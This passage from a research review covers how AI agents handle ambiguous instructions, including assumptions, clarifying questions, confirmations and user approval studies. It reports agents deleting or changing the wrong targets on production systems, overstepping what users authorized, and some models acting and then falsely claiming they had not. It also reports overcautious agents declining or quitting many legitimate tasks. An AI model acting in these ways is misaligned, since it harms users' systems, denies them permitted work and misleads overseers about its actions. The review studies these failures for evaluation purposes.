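Going by its percentages, DR Tulu asked for clarification on one of the 499 ResearchQA questions, stated assumptions on 63 and did neither on 435. GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked more than rarely. If the grader gave GPT-5.4's requests for clarification no marks, they would account for up to 11 of the 39.5 points it lost on ResearchQA.

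GPT-5.4 mini assigned the classes, and it agreed closely with human labels on 192 responses (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The name "unaware" is too strong, since an agent may notice a gap and not mention it. The labels also drew on the agent's recorded reasoning, so the user may never have seen some "stated" assumptions.

Assume runs, in which the agent stated an assumption, lost more quality than Unaware runs in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues warn that stated assumptions "do not guarantee better answers" and may accompany worse ones. They suggest this may be because the agents chose when to state an assumption and did so mainly when the gap was severe.

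The severity of the gaps could explain the whole difference between the Assume and Unaware runs. Suppose a mild gap lowers the score by 10 points and a severe one by 40, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If the agent states one for 5 of 100 mild gaps and 30 of 100 severe ones, the Assume runs lose an average of 35.7 points and the Unaware runs 22.7.

The grading may also contribute, because when an answer openly covers two readings, like the one about the fungus, half of it is about a reading the grading doesn't call for. The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. To find out whether stating assumptions does harm, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by telling the agent to state its assumptions in half of the runs on each question. They would also have to let a user respond.

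### Requirements that models meet without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied defaults across many requirements at once. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its job, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

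Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that rate for 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Failures in agent tasks probably resemble the second kind more closely, because the missing detail tends to be specific to the situation.

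These defaults were also unstable. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the developer updated the model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, about twice the share for stated ones. Outputs from one version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than outputs from a version released three months earlier. A good default in one test is therefore weak evidence that the model's next version will share it.

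Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solved the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Newer models may handle long lists better. The study covered single responses rather than multi-step work, and "important to one of three annotators" is a rough measure of what users want.

### Comparing defaults with people's choices

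To apply the second criterion properly, a grader needs to know the distribution of real users' wishes. Few studies have compared that distribution with agents' defaults, and the closest known one concerns experts. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about a stock market fund, in a study modeled on an earlier one of 164 teams of finance researchers. All 150 agents estimated changes by fitting a trend line. None used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it.

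The agents' defaults also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic, and every Opus agent used another. For trading volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Volume fell by 4.6% a year in shares but rose by 6.1% a year in dollars, so that choice determined the answer. An agent that makes the same choice in every run may do so only because its model family tends to.

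A language model's answer about what most users want can depend on which model is asked. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open models generate preferences for flights, restaurants and products. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models agreed little with each other, even on the most common preferences. A benchmark that used one of them to decide what "most users" want would favor agents built on similar models.

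### Scoring what the agent discloses

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company tests the whole document with a small number of examples, so few of them can concern assumptions.

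No well-known benchmark for agents separately scores how clearly they disclose their assumptions, but two score something similar. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents recover from errors, and it scores telling the user about an error separately from correcting it. The model judge has to quote the message in which the agent admits the error, and if the quotation isn't in the conversation, the agent gets no credit. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) gives agents access to only some of the relevant documents and scores how well they report what is missing, which requires more than a vague hedge. A test of assumptions could borrow both rules, so that an agent would get full marks for "This covers July to September" but none for "I made some reasonable assumptions about dates."

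Even a clearly stated assumption helps only if the user acts on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people judged whether a web agent's answers were correct. For half of the answers they saw the usual record of the agent's steps, and for the other half they saw an interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the usual record and 37 of 48 with the new interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the usual record and 4.8 with the new interface. One participant accepted results partly because the assumptions "make sense to me". The study is small, and the interface also put green check marks beside requirements, which may have caused some of the extra confidence.

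Naming the alternatives seems to work better than naming only the choice. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 48 people the results of data analyses. In one condition, people saw a single analysis with an extreme result, its choices, and the reasons for them. In the other, they saw three or nine analyses that made different choices. People who saw the alternatives gave the extreme results 0.28 less weight, on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it. They also spent over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Few people thought of specific alternatives unprompted, even though the single analysis listed its choices. For the sales report, "Sales rose 4% last quarter but are down 2% for the year to date" would probably prompt more corrections than a note that only states the period.

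### The cost of changing a default

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them when a new instruction arrives. Some actions change nothing, such as reading the sales data. Some can be reversed exactly, such as saving a draft. Others can only be compensated for, such as emailing the board, which the agent can follow with a correction. A few can be neither reversed nor compensated for. A grader could use these classes to score a default without knowing what the user wanted.

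The software's default is not always the safe one. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent running GPT-4.1 to share notes with someone they hardly knew, and the agent left the access setting at "Full Access". The user could withdraw access later but could not take back any copies the other person had made.

Corrections also take more effort as work accumulates. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents a series of requests that built on one another. Work that rested on an unnoticed mistake failed the next request far more often, while repaired work was as reliable as work that had never been wrong. The paper studied mistakes rather than reasonable defaults, but an unnoticed wrong default would probably do similar damage.

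The last three criteria can be combined into one figure. Let s be the share of users whom the default suits, d the chance that one of the others notices it in time, F the cost of fixing it and M the cost if nobody notices. Then

expected loss = (1 − s) × (d × F + (1 − d) × M)

Suppose that M is 10, and that the penalty is 1 for fixing a draft and 6 for correcting an email to the board. Suppose also that users notice a wrong period 80% of the time if the first line states the period, and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

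| Report | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Last quarter, stated, saved as a draft | 1.12 |
| Year to date, stated, saved as a draft | 2.10 |
| Last quarter, stated, emailed to the board (Agent A) | 2.72 |
| Year to date, not stated, saved as a draft (Agent B) | 6.15 |

Agent B has more than twice Agent A's expected loss, even though only Agent B matched the hidden specification. Using a less popular period in a clearly labeled draft also does better than using the most popular one and sending the report straight to the board. These numbers are invented, and a benchmark would have to measure s by surveying users and d by watching them read reports.

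## Do agents confirm before consequential actions when instructions are ambiguous?

An agent can know exactly what it is about to do and still need the user's approval. It might ask, "I'm about to email the salary report to the 14 people in finance. Shall I go ahead?" This is a confirmation, which seeks permission for a particular action. A clarifying question, such as "Which group do you mean by 'the team'?", seeks a missing fact. *DelegationBench* (2026) scores the two separately because they call for different fixes.

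A confirmation helps with ambiguity only if it names the target and effect of the action, so that the user can catch a wrong guess. If an agent is about to send a message to the finance group but the user meant the sales group, "Shall I send this to the finance group?" gives the user a chance to object, but "Shall I send it?" does not.

### Checking what the agent did as well as its reply

An agent can act on an ambiguous request and mention the ambiguity only afterward. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes cancellation requests that match more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. A grader needs both the agent's final message and the records, because the message alone might make such an agent look cautious, and the records alone don't show whether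 an agent that held off also asked the user.

*AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single element that should make the agent decline or ask, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action, contradictory requirements or high stakes. A program checks whether the agent took the action, and a model judge reads the reply. About half the pairs only request information, so the judge alone decides those. The table shows what 17 models did on the tasks where they should have declined or asked.

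| | Reply declines or asks | Reply does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Agent held back | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Agent went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Only the 59.9% counts as correct. Checking only actions would also have passed the 17.8% in which the agent did no harm but gave the user no explanation, and checking only replies would have passed the 2.6% in which the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't. Some models made this false claim more often, including GPT-5.1, which did so in 10.1% of its runs on tasks that involved changing something. Seven models canceled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

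On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those they should not have. They were no more careful when an action would change something, correctly holding back on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the requests for information. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, respectively.

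In the high-stakes category, models got between 6.7% and 53.3% of pairs right. Some of those failures are debatable. For example, "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel" is meant to prompt a confirmation, but the user has named the action, the content and the destination, so an agent that complies may be doing what the user wants.

Telling agents to be careful helped some models and hurt another. A strict instruction to check each request before acting raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% of pairs to 62.9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2%, because Opus then declined or questioned 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%.

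In ToolEmu, an earlier test published in 2024, a language model imitated the tools' responses, so there was no real environment to inspect. A model also graded each run for safety and helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu as having 144 harmless but underspecified requests that involve tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 models when to quit a task, which raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Because every request in ToolEmu carries a risk, the experiment can't show how many safe tasks the same instruction would make an agent abandon. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 in *AgentAbstain* suggests that the number could be large.

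### Infrastructure commands with an unclear target

A wrong guess can do much more harm on systems that other people depend on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building, releasing and running software. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior, including GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017.

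Every family has one environment and one correct action. The researchers varied only the wording of the request, in three ways.

| What varies | Levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | The request fully states the action | Little context, with hints of a production system |
| Certainty of target | 4 | The request names one object in full | A phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects |
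| Extent of possible damage | 2 | The action affects a contained system | The action affects a shared or production system, and nobody can undo a mistake |

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and checks for three outcomes:

- Safe success: the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more.
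- Wrong target: the agent acted on an object other than the intended one.
- Excessive scope: the agent did more than the task required, for example by using a broader or more destructive command.

Suppose the user wants one old branch deleted. Deleting only that branch counts as a safe success, and deleting a similar branch instead counts as a wrong target. Deleting every branch with "old" in its name counts as both a wrong target and excessive scope, even though the intended branch is among them.

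Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, none of which is among the strongest models available. They ran all three in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and the first two also in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The "boundary violated" columns count runs with a wrong target, excessive scope or both.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Boundary violated | Boundary violated, among runs that acted | Asked a question |
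|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode: Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex: Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode: DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because three-quarters of the prompts don't fully identify the target. The researchers also switched off per-action approval, so every command ran without a person seeing it first. The test therefore measures whether an agent stops on its own, whereas many real users would have had a chance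 to intervene.

The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. It compares the lowest and highest levels of each factor, averaged over the other two factors.

| Factor and level | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in full | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least certain | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
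| Intent least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Widespread damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An unclear target did the most harm. Agents acted somewhat less often when the target was unclear (59.5% of runs, compared with 70.9% when the request named it in full), but when they did act, they were rarely right. In the logs, they inferred a plausible target from what they found in the environment and acted on it. Even when the request named the target in full, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

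Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was widespread (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the harm of a wrong guess should have held back more when the damage could be widespread. These averages give extra weight to DeepSeek V4, which acted about 83% of the time in both cases, but the change was also small among the other four combinations, ranging from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4.

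The design may still understate how much the risk of damage affects agents' behavior. Only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same system in both cases. The prompts with the least clear intent also contained hints of a production system, and agents acted on 58.5% of those, compared with 72.3% when the intent was fully stated. Caution about damage could explain some of that drop, but the experiment can't separate it from uncertainty about what the user wanted.

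The rate of excessive scope also varied with the kind of system. It occurred in 59.8% of all runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with 14% to 38% in the other seven categories. Tasks in the first two categories often require agents to edit shared settings, where a change meant for one service can affect others.

### Asking more without overstepping less

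The harness had a large effect on how often Codex-5.1-mini asked questions. It asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask, but they didn't test this. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 hardly ever asked.

The model asked more questions in Codex, but this didn't make it safer. It violated a boundary in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and its rate of safe success was 10 percentage points lower in Codex. It seems to have asked in cases it would otherwise have handled correctly and guessed in cases where it should have asked. However, the benchmark has no simulated user to reply, so some of those questions might have led to a safe success if answered.

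Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that sees several possible targets has an obvious question to ask. When a dangerous command has a clear target, no information is missing, so the agent should ask for confirmation instead. In Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 47.1% of runs with widespread damage and 42.0% of runs with contained damage. Ji and colleagues call this flat, though the small difference is in the right direction.

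### When the user says what to confirm

Agents ask for approval more reliably when the user has specified when to ask. *AppWorld-UL* has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps for activities such as shopping, email and payments. Of these, 102 require a confirmation, 102 are underspecified, 102 are impossible as stated, and 210 combine these conditions. To succeed, an agent must produce the right final state and ask every required question. The table shows results for agents that work by writing code.

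| Model | Confirmation: success | Confirmation: required questions asked | Underspecified: success | Underspecified: required questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 67.7% | 75.6% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.7% | 76.6% | 36.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 75.1% | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 75.1% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0% | 77.5% | 28.4% | 51.0% |
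| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.0% | 75.1% | 25.5% | 48.0% |

Each of the six models asked roughly three-quarters of the required questions on the confirmation tasks, well above their rates on the underspecified tasks. But the confirmation tasks usually tell the agent what to look for. In one, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the user asks the agent to check with them if the amount doesn't match the total price. The agent has to notice the mismatch, but it doesn't have to judge for itself that a purchase is risky. The general prompt also tells agents to ask for help instead of making assumptions. These results are therefore good evidence that agents can follow a rule about confirmation most of the time, but weak evidence that they would confirm without one.

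The user's replies affected how often GPT-5.5 succeeded. It completed 58.8% of the confirmation tasks normally, 22.6% when the simulated user refused to answer, and 76.5% when the model was given all the answers at the start.

The main score doesn't penalize unnecessary requests, so an agent could do well on this benchmark and still ask for approval far too often. In one task, the user wants a coffee maker and two products meet the requirements. The agent has no reason to ask for approval, but it loses no points if it does. The designers chose this rule because an agent can have good reasons for a question they didn't anticipate. On the confirmation tasks, the designers expected between 64% and 73% of the questions these agents asked.

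### What a 93% approval rate shows

Constant confirmation requests interrupt people and may also lead them to stop reading the requests. Researchers often support this point with Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, as Ji and colleagues do in their introduction. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or period for it. Claude Code asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, so most of these prompts reflect a fixed rule rather than the agent's judgment that an action was risky. A later Anthropic page, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

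A high approval rate shows that most approval prompts don't change what the agent does, but not that people approve without reading. If 95 of every 100 commands are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 95%, the same rate as a user who rejects five at random. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know which commands people should have rejected.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93% figure. It also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers failed to reject the command even early on. But the testers had none of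 their own work at stake, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Asking for confirmation is less useful when the user doesn't read the request carefully. Suppose an email has a 20% chance of going to the wrong group, which would lose 30 points. If the user always catches the mistake, asking saves 0.2 × 30 = 6 points on average, before subtracting any penalty for the interruption. If the user catches it 17% of the time, asking saves about 1 point, and at 5% it saves 0.3. Unnecessary requests may therefore make necessary ones less useful by making users less attentive.

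The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. All the reports involve damage, so they can't show how often approval prevents it.

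Vague instructions are also hard for an automatic reviewer to interpret. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly given permission to overwrite the project's history.

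## When do people want an AI system to ask?

A question that is worth asking by the value-of-information rule can still annoy the person answering it, and people sometimes welcome questions that don't improve the result. Most of the evidence about what people want comes from experiments with search engines and chat assistants, and from records of people working with a coding agent. Little comes from agents working on deliberately underspecified tasks.

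### Good and bad questions in search

According to *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022), Zamani and colleagues sorted clarifying questions into types based on user studies and analyzed how people engage with them. Part of this work used Bing, which showed a clarifying question in a panel on the results page. The review *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) reports that the panel improved people's experience, judging by their clicks. Clicks are indirect evidence, because a person may click out of curiosity, or ignore a good question because the results already contain the answer.

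*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) measured people's satisfaction and performance in a controlled study of high-, medium- and low-quality questions. High-quality questions helped people search, but medium- and low-quality ones did harm, so a searcher may be better off with no question than with a mediocre one. People's engagement also depended on how good the search results were and how difficult the task seemed. *Asking Clarifying Questions*, another user study of web search, found that showing only the good questions brought larger gains for less effort. A test that gives credit for every relevant question could therefore reward some that people would rather not see.

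The same review describes a voice search study in which people had a better experience when the system asked them to clarify, even when its results were no better. User satisfaction may therefore be weak evidence that a clarifying question improved the results.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with an answer after an assistant has asked them questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half the participants two clarifying questions before answering and answered the other half immediately. Each person completed three of six scenarios.

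Every scenario had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference the person hadn't yet expressed. In one scenario, the person was buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it, and either choice could meet the deadline.

To control the mistakes, the researchers assembled the responses from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Each person received three responses, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty response about the lock might meet the user's wish to fit it themselves but mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake by comparing the response with them.

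In the group with questions, one mistake concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and the other concerned the part it hadn't. After reading each response, people either accepted it or chose paragraphs to change and wrote a request. The table's last column gives the result of the researchers' statistical tests.

| Measure | No questions | After questions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
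| Time spent reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Planted mistakes named in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Responses that drew a request based on preference | 19% | 11% | Yes |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
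| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who were asked questions felt better understood and had less reason to request changes to suit their tastes. But they read the responses more quickly and accepted more of the faulty ones. The reading time excludes the time they spent answering questions, so the table doesn't show which group finished sooner.

People accepted more faulty responses when the assistant had asked them questions, and nearly all of the increase involved mistakes in the parts of the decision it had asked about. They accepted 60% of the responses with a mistake in one of those parts and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere, which is close to the 39% accepted by the group that was asked no questions. They also named the mistake less often when the assistant had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%).

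Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their choice. The experiment can't separate these, because everyone who answered questions got a response based on their answers, while the program chose preferences at random for the group without questions. A third group, with preferences taken from an earlier survey, would receive personalized responses without the exchange.

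Questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, whether correct or faulty. The figures don't suggest that people became worse at telling the two apart. Without questions, they accepted correct responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. The evidence that questions led people to overlook more mistakes is weaker, since the groups didn't differ significantly in the mistakes they named or in those they later said they had noticed.

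People didn't always correct the mistakes they noticed. After the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the person had seen it. People had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had seen the mistake. Some may have thought it unimportant, and others may have wrongly remembered seeing it once it was explained.

The participants had no personal stake in the lock or the apartment, and the only mistakes in the study were broken requirements. Other kinds of mistakes may be harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error.

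### Satisfaction and correctness need separate scores

The assistant that asked questions would have scored higher on satisfaction alone, although its users accepted more faulty responses. Checking only the responses would not have revealed this difference, because both groups received the same proportion of faulty ones. Researchers need to score whether the result meets the requirements separately from how people felt about the exchange. They could also measure how often people catch a planted mistake, since an agent's questions can change that too.

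Combining the scores requires an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 responses break a requirement, and people accept correct and faulty responses at the rates in the experiment. Without questions, they would accept 3.9 faulty responses and ask for changes to 35.1 correct ones. After questions, those numbers would be 5.2 and 21.6. The questions would therefore prevent 13.5 unnecessary requests for changes but let through 1.3 more mistakes, which is worthwhile unless a mistake does more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary request.

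In the experiment itself, two-thirds of the responses were faulty. At that rate, asking questions would save 5 requests per 100 responses but let through nearly 9 more mistakes. The same readiness to accept answers could therefore be appropriate with a reliable agent but harmful with an unreliable one. People may also become more careful as they encounter more mistakes, and good questions may prevent some mistakes. The calculation leaves out both effects, which a real test would have to measure.

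Most other studies of chat assistants measure only one side of this. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) had 130 people compare an assistant designed to ask about their health concerns with the model it was developed from. They preferred the new assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers, and its efficiency. These impressions are good evidence that people liked the assistant but little evidence that its information was more accurate.

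Tix and Binsted studied both the follow-up questions and the document that resulted. In their pilot study, people requested a short document such as an email and answered questions about it. The researchers compared how satisfied people were with the result and with a version written from the original request alone. Zheng and colleagues cite a later study of document writing as evidence that people prefer results written after questions. The benefit probably depends on whether the answers change the document. A preference for one version also doesn't show that it contains fewer mistakes.

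### Asking before or after the answer

Zheng and colleagues' assistant always asked before it answered, though it could have given a provisional answer first and then asked what to change. Jung, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Ask Before or After? Clarification Timing and User Experience in Generative AI*. According to Zheng and colleagues, the study found that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence but demand more mental effort.

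Their own results differ on both points. People who answered questions did not find the responses harder to evaluate, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, and choosing between them is probably easier than writing a reply to an open question.

The results for trust depended on how the researchers asked about it. Of the people who had answered questions, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more, but they did not rate their trust in the assistant significantly higher than the group without questions did. One measure concerns the response and the other the assistant, but the result is still a reason to compare groups instead of relying on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

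Asking afterward gives the user something concrete to react to, which is an advantage as long as the agent can still revise its work. These chat studies don't test that condition, because their assistants only gave answers.

### How often people and agents interrupt each other

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 500,000 Claude Code sessions in which people were doing their own work. It counted how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification and how often the user interrupted it. The agent asked more often than people interrupted, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic, which apparently took the figures from Anthropic's chart.

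Anthropic also examined samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common reasons it found.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
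| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about a vague or incomplete request, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how agents handle underspecified tasks. A choice of approaches can also involve an unstated preference, but it may arise even when the request is complete. The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections probably include cases where an earlier question would have helped, but they also include ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

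The data can't show whether people wanted the questions. Anthropic notes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Researchers could find out by showing users some of the moments when the agent asked, soon afterward, and having them say whether it should have asked, guessed or looked for the answer. They would also need to include moments when the agent didn't ask, to find questions that people wanted but never got.

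People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

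That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it. Claude Code also required approval by default, so new users may have approved each step only because they hadn't changed the setting. The records come from one company's product and mostly concern programming, where people can test the result before they rely on it.

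### Turning preferences into test conditions

Some people want to approve every step, and others want to hear from the agent only when it has finished. A benchmark with a single penalty for questions doesn't account for this difference. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) makes such preferences part of the test. It defines 31 settings across 14 attributes of an interaction, including how often the agent seeks confirmation, how it handles errors and how fast it proceeds.

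They started with tasks from an existing test of tool use and rewrote the detailed instructions as broader requests. GPT-4.1 then played a user with one of the 31 preferences, and had to reveal the preference through its behavior without stating it. A user who likes a fast pace, for example, might put the whole request in one short message.

To make the agent's behavior measurable, the researchers had it message the user through tools. Some tools explain what the agent is doing while it keeps working, and others pause the work until the user replies. The record of a run therefore includes each explanation and confirmation alongside the searches and file changes. A model judge compares this record with the sequence expected for the user's preference.

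The table applies the idea to the request "send the report to the team". The conditions are illustrative and don't come from the benchmark.

| Preference | One user | Another user | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Approves the draft, the group and the email | Approves only the final email | How often the agent stops for approval, and before which actions |
| Initiative | Wants to choose between the drafts | Wants the agent to choose | Whether the agent offers a choice before it opens an email |
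| Visibility | Wants to know how the agent identified the group | Wants only the result | Whether the agent explains its search |

Li and colleagues tested four models from 2025 with and without an example of an earlier conversation with the user. When the models were given the example and told to infer the user's preferences from it, their average score for matching those preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most (3.14 to 4.15) and Kimi K2 the least (3.32 to 3.46). The average score for overall experience, across seven measures such as efficiency and mental load, rose by 7.6%.

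All of these users were simulated, and the four models being tested also served as the judges. The only evidence from people comes from five volunteers who rated 20 of the conversations. Their average ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.52 to 0.78, including 0.75 for how well the agent matched the user's preference. This modestly supports using the models to rate conversations. It doesn't show how common each preference is, or whether people who hold it would be happier with the adapted agent, because the volunteers were rating an agent's conversations with simulated users.

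A user's preference about interruptions shouldn't always decide whether an agent asks for confirmation. A user who dislikes interruptions may still expect one when the agent might email salaries to the wrong group. A benchmark could vary the preference and the possible harm separately, and score whether the agent respects the preference without ignoring the harm.

### What might change people's wishes

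The value-of-information rule implies that people should accept more questions when a wrong guess would do more harm. None of these studies tests whether they do. The decisions in Zheng and colleagues' study had no consequences for the participants, and Anthropic compared tasks by complexity rather than stakes. Sending an email is simpler than writing a compiler, but a mistaken email may do more harm than a failed compiler because it may be impossible to undo. A direct test would keep the question the same and vary only the stakes, for example by making the report public in one condition and confidential in the other.

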